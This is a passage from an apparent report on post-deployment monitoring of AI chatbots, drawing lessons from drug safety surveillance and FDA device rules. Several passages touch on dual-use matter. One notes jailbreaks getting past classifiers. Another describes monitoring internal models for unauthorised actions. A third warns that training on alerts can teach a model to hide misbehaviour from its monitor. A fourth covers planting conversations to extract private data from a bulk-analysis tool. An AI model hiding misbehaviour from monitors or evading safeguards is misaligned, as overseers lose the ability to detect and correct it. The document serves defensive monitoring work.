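The test questions should also resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, which outsiders cannot do because they lack the data. OpenAI has therefore studied whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, can stand in for its own recent traffic. If it can, a regulator or a university could repeat the test without seeing anyone's private messages. Such a collection would need regular updates, though, because people's questions change.

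Monitoring real conversations avoids the problem of choosing questions, and it has its own arithmetic. As before, let r be the rate of harm and N the number of conversations a day. The provider checks a share f of conversations with a classifier, a program that sorts them into harmful and harmless. The classifier's sensitivity s is the share of harmful conversations that it recognises. It then catches rNfs harms a day on average, and the chance that it catches at least one in T days is

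1 − exp(−rNfsT).

This reaches 95% when T is about 3/(rNfs). By then, rNT harms have occurred, which is about 3/(fs) and does not depend on the rate of harm or the number of users. Providers of large and small systems that monitor equally well should therefore expect about the same number of harms before they notice a fault, but the small provider will take longer to notice it.

The table applies this to the chatbot's two harms a day, with a sensitivity of 80%. For complaints, the share of harms caught is the share of injured people who write to the provider, assuming staff recognise every report.

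| Source of evidence | Share of harms caught | Days until a 95% chance of one detection | Harms by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all conversations | 80% | 2 | 4 |
| Classifier on a random 10% | 8% | 19 | 37 |
| Classifier on a random 1% | 0.8% | 187 | 375 |
| Complaints, if one injured person in five writes | 20% | 7.5 | 15 |
| Complaints, if one in 100 writes | 1% | 150 | 300 |

Complaints are a surprisingly effective way to find harms. If one in five people harmed by a system complains, a working complaints desk will find more cases than a classifier that reads a tenth of all conversations, without anyone having to search private messages. However, a provider rarely knows whether one in five harmed people complains or one in 100.

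The formula also assumes that the classifier misses harms at random. If the classifier misses every wrong dose given in Portuguese, for example, waiting longer will not reveal those cases.

### Classifiers and false alarms

Providers can run classifiers on the user's messages, the model's replies, or both. A probe is a small classifier that needs little compute because it uses the model's activations, the numbers the model produces internally as it processes a conversation. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research roundup, compares systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that both begin with probes. Anthropic's system checks the whole exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's system targets help with cyberattacks and checks only the user's side. In the Google DeepMind study, known jailbreaks (prompts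 that get around a model's safeguards) succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method the researchers used.

Checking only users' messages can work for misuse, because the request itself is often suspicious. It would not find the painkiller fault, where the question is innocent and the answer is wrong. A classifier that reads the answer needs the correct dose for comparison, and if it takes that dose from the same faulty table as the chatbot, it will miss almost every wrong answer.

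Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose that a classifier checks 20 million conversations a day, two of which are harmful, and that it flags 80% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the others. Each day it would produce an average of 1.6 true alerts and 20,000 false ones, so about one alert in 12,500 would be real. At two minutes per alert, the provider would need 83 full-time reviewers. Strangers would also be reading 20,000 harmless conversations a day, many of them about people's health. Staff can raise the threshold for an alert to reduce false alarms, but the classifier will then miss more of the harmful conversations.

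The usual solution is a two-stage review, in which a slower and more capable model rereads whatever the first classifier flags. Suppose this model passes on 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. People then receive about 200 alerts a day, of which 1.4 are real, and one reviewer can read them in under seven hours. The share of harms caught falls only from 80% to 72%. Even if the second model costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first, it adds only 10% to the total cost, because it reads only one conversation in 1,000. The second stage also protects privacy, since people open 200 conversations a day instead of 20,000.

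These figures are somewhat optimistic. The harmless conversations that reach the second model are the ones that looked harmful to the first, so a false-alarm rate of 1% is harder to achieve on them than on ordinary traffic. Reviewers who see one real case among 140 alerts may also start to dismiss every alert.

Both systems in the roundup pass suspicious cases from the probe to a language model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain. Probes flag activity, a model reviews it, an AI agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and finally a human responds. This system monitors the company's internal traffic, where the main concern is that a model itself will do something unauthorised. Public traffic is harder to monitor in some ways, because users may also be trying to deceive the monitor.

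A provider also has to measure the sensitivity of its monitoring, which it can do by planting known cases. If the classifier finds 80 out of 100, its true sensitivity for cases of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat them, and audits current internal traffic. Audits matter because the most important misses may not resemble the cases testers thought to plant. But auditing public traffic is impractical for very rare harms. If the chatbot's classifier misses 0.4 harms a day, auditors would have to read about 50 million unflagged conversations to find one.

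Using the alerts to train the model is risky because training can reward the model for hiding its misbehaviour from the monitor as well as for behaving better. Both reduce the number of alerts, so fewer alerts don't show that the model has improved. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem in its account of monitoring agents. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training as an independent check.

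### Analysing conversations in bulk

A classifier finds only the kinds of harm it is designed to find. To find others, Anthropic developed a tool that it introduced in *Clio* (2024) and now calls Anthropic Insights. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how it works. A small language model first summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. The tool then groups similar summaries and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Finally, another model grades the description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more is acceptable.

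Staff can therefore look for patterns in millions of conversations without reading them. *Clio* reports that this revealed coordinated misuse, such as several accounts generating spam automatically, which can be hard to recognise from any one conversation. This approach is also useful when a provider does not yet know what to expect, such as after releasing a new capability or before an election.

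The same protections make the tool unsuitable for finding the painkiller fault. There are 14 harmful conversations in a week, and the tool discards groups that small. If it groups them with other questions about painkillers, the description will be that users ask about doses, which is accurate but doesn't reveal the fault. Rao and colleagues quote the tool's developers on this trade-off between privacy and granularity, and on the tool's inability to establish definitively what a user intended.

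The privacy protection is also incomplete. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of the system, not Anthropic's live one, on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. They could extract medical details from up to 65% of their targets by planting conversations of their own, and the automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access restrictions.

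The issue became more pressing in August 2026, when Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data. Anthropic reported that independent testers could not re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not consider people who plant conversations and then read the published results. In their view, the system's privacy now depends mainly on the difficulty of inserting enough conversations, possibly millions. Most users would expect a stronger assurance when they discuss an illness, even if that difficulty is a real obstacle.

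Some systems instead offer a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the results can reveal about any one person. This limit also makes it harder to notice something that has happened to only a few people. A provider probably needs bulk analysis with strong privacy protection to find broad patterns, as well as narrow searches to investigate specific suspicions, with a record of who opened which conversation and why.

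### What people report

Complaints are the best evidence of what happened after a conversation, because the person who fell ill knows it and the chatbot's logs do not show it. But attendees at NIST's workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Others do not know that they can report a problem, or find it too much trouble. Under the painkiller plan, the chance of receiving two reports in a given week is about 77% if one injured person in five reports the injury, but less than 1% if one in 100 does. A visible report button beside every medical answer might therefore help find more harms than a better classifier would. Drug regulators have developed statistical methods for finding patterns in large collections of such reports.

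A complaint intrudes little on privacy because the person decides what to disclose, though it may well contain medical information. Anonymous channels protect people who fear consequences, such as employees, but staff cannot ask an anonymous person for missing details, such as which medicine was involved.

Users also react to failures without complaining, by rephrasing a question, correcting the answer or giving up. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, to read such reactions and work out what went wrong, even where users did not realise it themselves. This can uncover failures that nobody had listed in advance. However, it requires models to read private conversations, and it works only if the user reacts to the failure. Someone who is confidently told the wrong dose of a medicine may just say thank you.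 The method will also tend to miss flattery, which people like, and harm to anyone outside the conversation.

Bug bounties attract people who are good at getting around safeguards. They don't compromise users' privacy, because participants use their own accounts. They can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens to ordinary users. Participants also look for the failures that the bounty rewards, so a bounty for jailbreaks will not produce many reports of other failures, such as bad advice about painkillers.

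A deployer, such as the bank with the customer-service assistant, can compare the assistant's advice with what customers then did with their money. But the bank may be unable or unwilling to share this information with the provider, because it may have promised customers confidentiality, the logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and a report about a fault could embarrass it. Providers can avoid some of these problems by asking in the contract for numbers instead of transcripts, such as how many conversations the assistant held each week with each model version and how many complaints followed.

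Many deployers would have little to send. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored their AI systems in production. Deployers also miss some AI use. Attendees at the NIST workshops pointed out that employees who have an approved AI tool may still put work questions to a chatbot through a personal account.

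Public incident databases collect cases from all providers, so one company can learn about a fault that another has already found. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697 by September 2026. Its entries rest largely on news reports, which tend to cover harms that are dramatic, easy to explain or already in court. Entries can also arrive late. One from September 2026 describes a case that a local station had reported in October 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Publishing incidents can also expose private information. Another entry's title names a patient and repeats a false claim about drug use that an AI note-taking tool had put in her medical record.

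Counts from such databases don't measure the rate of harm. Williams and Scurrell cite totals from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, which they consider severe underestimates. The increase could come from more use, more harm per use or more interest from journalists. The invented chatbot alone would harm twice as many people in a year as there were incidents recorded in 2025, but none of those harms would appear in the databases if nobody wrote about them.

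### Noticing a change

A count of harms means little without a baseline, the rate to expect if nothing has changed. Ideally the provider records the baseline before seeing the new figures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before they could look at real usage, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

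Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose monitoring models through a series of formal comparisons with such a baseline. They write about models that predict or diagnose illness, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. Staff first test whether the data have changed. If so, they test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ, which they choose in advance as the smallest decline that matters. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after launch.

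They distinguish three kinds of change, or drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers to them do not, as when more elderly people start using the chatbot. In label shift, some outcomes become more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a health authority lowers the recommended dose. Monitoring inputs alone would not detect concept drift, because people would still be asking the same questions. Detecting it requires up-to-date correct answers to compare against, which are often expensive or slow to arrive.

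Small changes are hard to see from day to day. Suppose users normally send an average of ten complaints a day about medical answers, most of them trivial, and an update raises the average to 14. Staff could set an alarm for any day with 21 or more complaints. Random variation would set it off less than once a year without the update, but after the update it would still take three weeks on average to go off.

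A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. If x is the day's count and k is a reference value between the old rate and the rate that staff want to detect, the sum S changes each day according to

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k).

Suppose k is 12 and the alarm is set at 15. If the seven days after the update bring 13, 16, 11, 15, 17, 12 and 16 complaints, S takes the values 1, 5, 4, 7, 12, 12 and 16. The alarm sounds on the seventh day, although no single day came near 21 complaints. With these settings, the chart detects such a rise after about eight days on average, and it too gives less than one false alarm a year.

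A team that runs an ordinary significance test every morning on all the data since an update, and acts on the first bad result, will eventually roll back a harmless update. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once. If the team runs it 20 times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%, and it keeps rising with further tests.

Sequential tests let staff check the data repeatedly. In a simple version, staff start with a score of 1 and multiply it each day by the probability of that day's count if the rate were 14, divided by its probability if the rate were still ten. If nothing has changed, the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often staff check. With the complaints above, the score is 12 on the fourth day and 68 on the fifth, so staff can act two days before the CUSUM alarm.

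This kind of test suits a change with a known date, such as an update. It is less suitable for permanent monitoring, because after three quiet months the score would be so close to zero that it might need another three months to reach 20 once a real increase began. The CUSUM never falls below zero, so it can still respond quickly after a quiet period, but it occasionally gives a false alarm.

None of these methods shows why a count has risen. A newspaper article about dangerous chatbots could double the complaints without any change in the answers, and a flu epidemic could double the questions about medicines. Dividing complaints by the number of medical conversations corrects for the epidemic but not for the article. A better classifier also raises the number of harms found. Staff can distinguish this from a real increase by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations,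 so the provider has to keep some.

Averages can hide a decline that affects only one group, as Dolin and colleagues point out, so a provider needs separate charts for different languages, topics and types of user. But if it keeps 500 charts and each gives one false alarm a year, staff will investigate more than one false alarm a day. Statistical methods can limit the share of alarms that are false, but they make detection somewhat slower. A sensible provider would reserve its most sensitive charts for the harms that would be worst to miss.

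### Harms that no single conversation shows

Checks on single replies cannot detect a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. Williams and Scurrell suggest measuring how long sessions last, how long a person takes to stop, how often they return, and how much they talk to AI compared with other people.

The first three of these can come from the provider's logs, but interpreting them is difficult. A student may use the chatbot all night before an exam, and lonely people may use it more without becoming lonelier because of it. To find out whether heavier use causes loneliness or the reverse, a provider could give a random half of willing users a reminder to take breaks, then ask all of them about their lives six months later. Contact with other people does not appear in the logs, so someone has to ask users about it.

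Long sessions and frequent returns can be signs of dependence, but product teams usually hope for them. The person who monitors dependence should therefore not have a bonus tied to growth.

Measuring dependence intrudes on privacy more than anything else a provider monitors. Staff need to link one person's conversations over months, whereas staff looking for wrong doses can check each conversation separately and then delete it. They may also need to know the person's age. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions, and attendees at NIST's workshops wanted to know whether a system's users were children, because this changes what is at stake. Asking everyone for proof of age would create a new collection of sensitive data. A panel of volunteers who agree to long-term study is a reasonable compromise, although the people who are struggling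 most may be the least likely to join.

An agent that works for hours has many more opportunities to do something unwanted than a chatbot that gives one reply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure in such a model, which tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Use by employees provides valuable early evidence without exposing customers, but employees are unlikely to use a model as the public does.

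Other harms affect many people but are too small to recognise in any one case. If the chatbot advised women to ask for 1% less than men with the same qualifications, each answer would look reasonable to both the user and a reviewer. Once somebody suspects the problem, staff can easily test for it without reading any conversations, by sending the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the suggested salaries typically vary by 10% from one answer to the next, about 1,600 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 30 million tests needed for the painkiller fault.

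## What drug safety monitoring achieves and what AI can copy

Regulators have monitored medicines after launch since the early 1960s, when thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Britain began collecting reports of suspected side effects on yellow cards in 1964, and many other countries set up similar schemes. This work, called pharmacovigilance, has to deal with harms that are rare, delayed or unreported, much as AI monitoring does. Its record over several decades shows how well it works.

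### From approval to withdrawal

A new medicine typically goes on sale after trials in a few thousand people. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the statistical rule of three. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, children and people with several illnesses, who may take the medicine later. Regulators therefore approve medicines while some questions remain open and order companies to keep studying them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attached at least one such requirement to 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

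In the European Union, the company also submits a risk management plan. The plan lists known risks, suspected risks and missing information, such as effects during pregnancy, and explains how the company will study or reduce each. AI providers could usefully copy the list of missing information. For the invented chatbot, the list might include the languages in which nobody has tested the medical answers.

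Once a medicine is on the market, safety monitoring relies heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients telling the company or the regulator when they suspect it caused a reaction. These spontaneous reports are voluntary for American doctors and patients, but the company must pass on those it receives. If a reaction is both serious and unexpected, the company has 15 calendar days to report it to the FDA. Serious reactions include those that kill someone or put them in hospital. An unexpected reaction is one that does not appear on the medicine's approved label, a definition that *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* also uses.

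Companies put most other reactions in periodic safety reports, which they send to the FDA every quarter for three years after approval and then every year. The reports group reactions together because one that looks unremarkable in a single patient may be part of a pattern across 50.

Active surveillance works without anyone having to suspect that a medicine caused harm. The FDA's Sentinel system, for instance, draws on insurance claims and medical records that stay with the insurers and hospitals. Each organisation runs the same query on its own data and sends back mainly totals. Analysts can then compare people who took a medicine with similar people who took another. They also know how many people were in each group, which they cannot learn from reports of suspected harm.

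If the evidence of harm holds up, the regulator can add a warning to the label, require a boxed warning (the most prominent kind), alert doctors and the public, limit who may prescribe or receive the medicine, or have it withdrawn. Withdrawal is rare. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on provisional evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 33 later received new warnings, six received boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons. A drug that harms some patients may be the best treatment for others, so it is often better to tell doctors whom it harms than to withdraw it.

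### Finding a signal among the reports

Regulators often do not know how many people take a medicine, so they cannot turn a number of reports into a rate of harm. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) avoids the problem by comparing reports with other reports:

PRR = (a/(a + b)) / (c/(c + d))

Here a is the number of reports that link the medicine to the reaction of interest, and b is the number that link it to any other reaction. The counts c and d are the equivalents for all other medicines in the database. Suppose the reports on a new painkiller look like this:

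| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other medicines | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 5% of the reports on the painkiller and 1% of the reports on other medicines, so the PRR is 5. British regulators' rule of thumb is to look more closely if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic here is about 63.

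This does not mean the painkiller makes liver failure five times as likely. A newspaper story may have prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Doctors may also prefer this painkiller for patients whose livers are already weak, in which case the illness led to the prescription.

The ratio can also hide a real danger. If the painkiller causes a harmless rash that brings in 1,600 more reports, liver failure falls to 20 reports out of 2,000, or 1%, and the PRR drops to 1 even though the number of liver failures hasn't changed. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that the drug is safe. A high ratio is a reason to read the 20 reports and look for the same pattern in medical records or a trial.

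### How much the system finds

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new therapeutics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted 123 safety events after approval: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. These affected 71 of the products (32%), and the median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

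It is hard to say whether 32% is a good result, because each event is a risk that the trials missed or underestimated but that monitoring later found. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports Downing's caution that the study could not show whether the FDA was finding the right number of events. That would require counting the harms that monitoring missed.

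Many AI providers replace a model within a year or so. If a warning took four years, hardly anyone would still be using the model, although its successors might have the same fault.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the official systems. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

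The variation is a bigger problem than the average, because a regulator could correct for under-reporting that was always 94%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so ten reports would represent about 56 cases at one end of this range and 500 at the other. Some of the variation may depend on who reports. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites the group's earlier finding that under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes, which training might improve.

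### RotaShield and Vioxx

A few reports can be enough to signal a problem if the harm is distinctive. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel into itself, compared with one of about 4,600 in the control groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label mentioned the condition and officials watched for more cases.

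By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine reactions, held 15 reports of the condition. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. About 51 in 100,000 infants developed the condition each year without the vaccine, so chance alone would produce about 15 cases in the week after 1.5 million doses. The 12 cases were therefore no more than expected if doctors had reported every case, but they almost certainly had not.

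The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause that month, while investigators compared vaccinated with unvaccinated infants. They found a sharp increase in risk soon after the first dose, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants. The episode also changed testing before launch. The next rotavirus vaccine, which reached the US market in 2006, had first gone through a trial of about 70,000 infants.

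The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, and it stayed on the market for over five years. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published Merck's VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with four who took naproxen. The article counted only 17 of the 20 because the other three had heart attacks after a cut-off date, and the journal's editors later criticised the omission.

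Merck said that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx did no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in April 2002. In 2004 a second trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people with a history of bowel polyps. There were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 0.78 with the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September.

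Whether the evidence justified withdrawing Vioxx earlier is still disputed. In *The Lancet* in December 2004, Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials that existed by the end of 2000. They found 2.3 times as many heart attacks with Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3) and argued that Merck should have withdrawn it years earlier. Merck replied that the excess came mainly from comparisons with naproxen and that its placebo-controlled trials had shown no excess.

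Merck's explanation was possible, but only if naproxen prevented about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Waiting for a better trial also put people at risk, because millions kept taking the drug. If the company and the FDA had agreed in 1999 on what result would lead to a withdrawal, VIGOR's results would have been harder to explain away. This is a good reason to set triggers before the data arrive.

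Vioxx harmed its users much more often than RotaShield did. APPROVe implies about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. But heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has no reason to suspect a painkiller. Intussusception is rare and striking, and it occurred within days of an injection whose date was recorded. Spontaneous reports are good at revealing unusual harms that follow quickly, but they often miss a moderate increase in a common one.

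If the chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose, the harm is relatively easy to trace, as it was with RotaShield, because the user falls ill within hours and can show a doctor the answer on a phone. Dependence on the chatbot is more like Vioxx. Many people are lonely for other reasons, so it is hard to tell when the chatbot is the cause.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Weidinger and colleagues want the AI field to learn from drug monitoring. They cite COVID-19 vaccines, where reports to VAERS helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. This led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Reports can also improve later tests. Those in an FDA database of medical device problems revealed failures linked to patients' race, which informed guidance on who should take part in trials. However, Weidinger and colleagues note that generative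 AI is harder to assess, partly because the same input can produce different outputs.

Above all, AI monitoring lacks an equivalent of the doctors who report drug reactions. Doctors can examine a patient, consider other causes and send a report to a known address, yet they report only a small share of reactions. Suppose people harmed by the chatbot reported 6% of cases, the median for medicines. The provider would have to wait 25 days for a 95% chance of at least one report, and by then 50 people would have fallen ill. In any given week, the provider would have about a 21% chance of receiving the two reports that trigger the painkiller plan. Pharmacists and poison centres already see the results of wrong doses, so adding a question about AI to their existing forms might be a cheap way to find more cases.

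The number of people exposed is easier to measure for AI than for drugs in some ways and harder in others. The provider of a hosted chatbot can count conversations more accurately than a drug company can count the pills people take, but it does not know how many users followed the chatbot's advice. For an open-weight model, nobody knows even how many conversations take place.

The PRR could help here because it does not require a count of users. Suppose 70 people a week complain about the chatbot's medical answers and three of them report a wrong dose. If other chatbots together receive 7,000 such complaints, 30 of them about wrong doses, the PRR is 10. But calculating it would require providers to pool their complaints and agree on what counts as a wrong dose.

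A pill made today should be the same as one made four years ago, but a chatbot may change every week, so a month of complaints may concern four versions. An AI provider should therefore record the exact model, system prompt and tools behind each answer, just as drug companies record batch numbers.

Once AI providers have that record, they can try to reproduce the problem more safely than doctors can. Doctors sometimes confirm that a medicine caused a reaction when it returns after the patient takes the medicine again, but they seldom risk this on purpose. Engineers can ask a saved version of the chatbot the same question 10,000 times without hurting anybody.

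Knowing how a chatbot answers does not always reveal how the answer affected the user. The link is clear if someone takes ten times the right dose on its advice and is poisoned, but if someone leaves a job after months of talking to it, even a complete log cannot show whether they would have left anyway. That would take a randomised comparison, which a provider could set up much faster than Merck could run a drug trial.

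The 15-day rule is also hard to transfer to AI, regardless of the reporting deadlines that AI laws set. The rule depends on which harms are unexpected, and an AI system has no approved label that lists its known harms. Providers could publish such a list, but they would have an incentive to make it very long so that almost no harm would count as unexpected.

Drug monitoring also assumes that most people have no reason to hide a harm. Someone who uses a chatbot for fraud will not report it, and the victims may not know that AI was involved. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and found the underlying technology for 15 of them in commercial products. But these 15 were ready only where the deployer cooperated and the user had low to medium capabilities.

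AI monitoring would probably gain more from copying the institutions of drug monitoring than from copying the report forms. A regulator that collects reports from competing companies can notice a pattern that no single company would see. It can also order a study when a company prefers an innocent explanation, as Merck did. For deployers, Sentinel may be the best model. The bank with the customer-service assistant, for example, could run a provider's query on its own logs without sharing any conversations. All of this requires a law or a contract that obliges companies to take part, but it doesn't require AI harms to resemble side effects.

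### Medical AI

The FDA already regulates AI that diagnoses illness or guides treatment as a medical device. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics find the monitoring of devices too lenient compared with that of drugs. There is also often little evidence before launch. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, including three of the 1,059 used in radiology.

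Plans for monitoring after launch also appear to be rare. Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of 9%, which appears to come from a 2024 review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues. They found that 9.0% of the approvals contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which is a narrower measure than having any monitoring plan. A manufacturer may monitor its product without mentioning it in the public documents, so the true share of tools with some kind of plan could be higher, but hospitals and patients cannot rely on a plan they know nothing about.

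Few failures reach the FDA's database of device problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023 had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had recalls. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. If software misses a tumour in a scan, the radiologist may not find out until the tumour has grown, and even then may not connect the delay to the software.

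*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* supports the less comforting explanation. It examined reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that much of the information was missing, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing on the size, origin or representativeness of the training data, which the paper describes as a source of the most significant risks. It suggests improving the database and developing surveillance that does not depend on reports of individual events.

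Continuous measurement would suit medical AI because its performance can decline without any one dramatic failure. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients correctly by risk, but their probabilities became less accurate. A doctor who treated everyone above a 20% predicted risk would gradually have treated too many or too few people. In another study, researchers repeated a set of radiology exam questions after several months, and GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of this may have been ordinary randomness rather than a change in the model, and repeating the questions on the same day would have shown how much.

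Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also doubt that complaints and reports of serious events are enough for generative AI in health (*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, 2026). They want developers to monitor drift and hospitals to monitor safety in their own work. They acknowledge that separate organisations hold the data, which makes it hard to connect an AI system's answer with what later happened to the patient.

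### Approving changes in advance

Regulators normally approve a particular version of a device, and a significant change requires a new application. This works badly for software that its maker wants to improve every month, and it can delay repairs. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes certain changes in advance and, if the regulator approves the plan, can make them without applying again. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

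FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and it remains non-binding. Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* reports that around 107 devices have been authorised with a plan.

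In August 2026 the IMDRF, an international group of medical device regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Changes made under such a plan must stay within the product's original purpose. The manufacturer must set numerical acceptance criteria before making the changes and have a mechanism that stops the release of any change that fails. Altering the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation, so a manufacturer cannot simply relax a criterion that its update did not meet.

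Suppose a hospital uses a version of the invented chatbot that the FDA regulates as a device. The plan might allow monthly updates to the dose tables if each new version answers 3,000 test questions without a tenfold error. But the painkiller fault affects only one dose question in 100,000, so the faulty tables would pass about 97% of the time. Approving changes in advance can speed them up and make testing more disciplined, but someone still has to monitor the updated product.

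These plans also cover only the changes that a manufacturer intends to make. Many medical products run on a general model from another company, which may update it at any time. In August 2026 the FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also asks whether model developers could give the FDA confidential information about a model for device makers to refer to in their applications.

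The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Manufacturers might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real answers and watch for declining performance. Accelerated approval of medicines provides some evidence on this trade-off, because it also lets products onto the market with less certainty. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many later safety events among those products as among others, after allowing for other characteristics. That may be acceptable for patients who have no other treatment. It is harder to justify for software that only adds convenience, especially if nobody checks that the promised monitoring takes place.

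The FDA has not adopted the idea. The paper proposes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500, with conflicting advice. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that they are neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

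The public chatbot would probably fall outside all of these arrangements. US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, and the provider offers the chatbot for general conversation, even if 200,000 conversations a day are about medicine doses. A medicine stays under surveillance even when doctors prescribe it for a purpose its maker never tested, but there is no comparable monitoring of a general chatbot that people use as a doctor.

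## Limiting harm in the first hours and days

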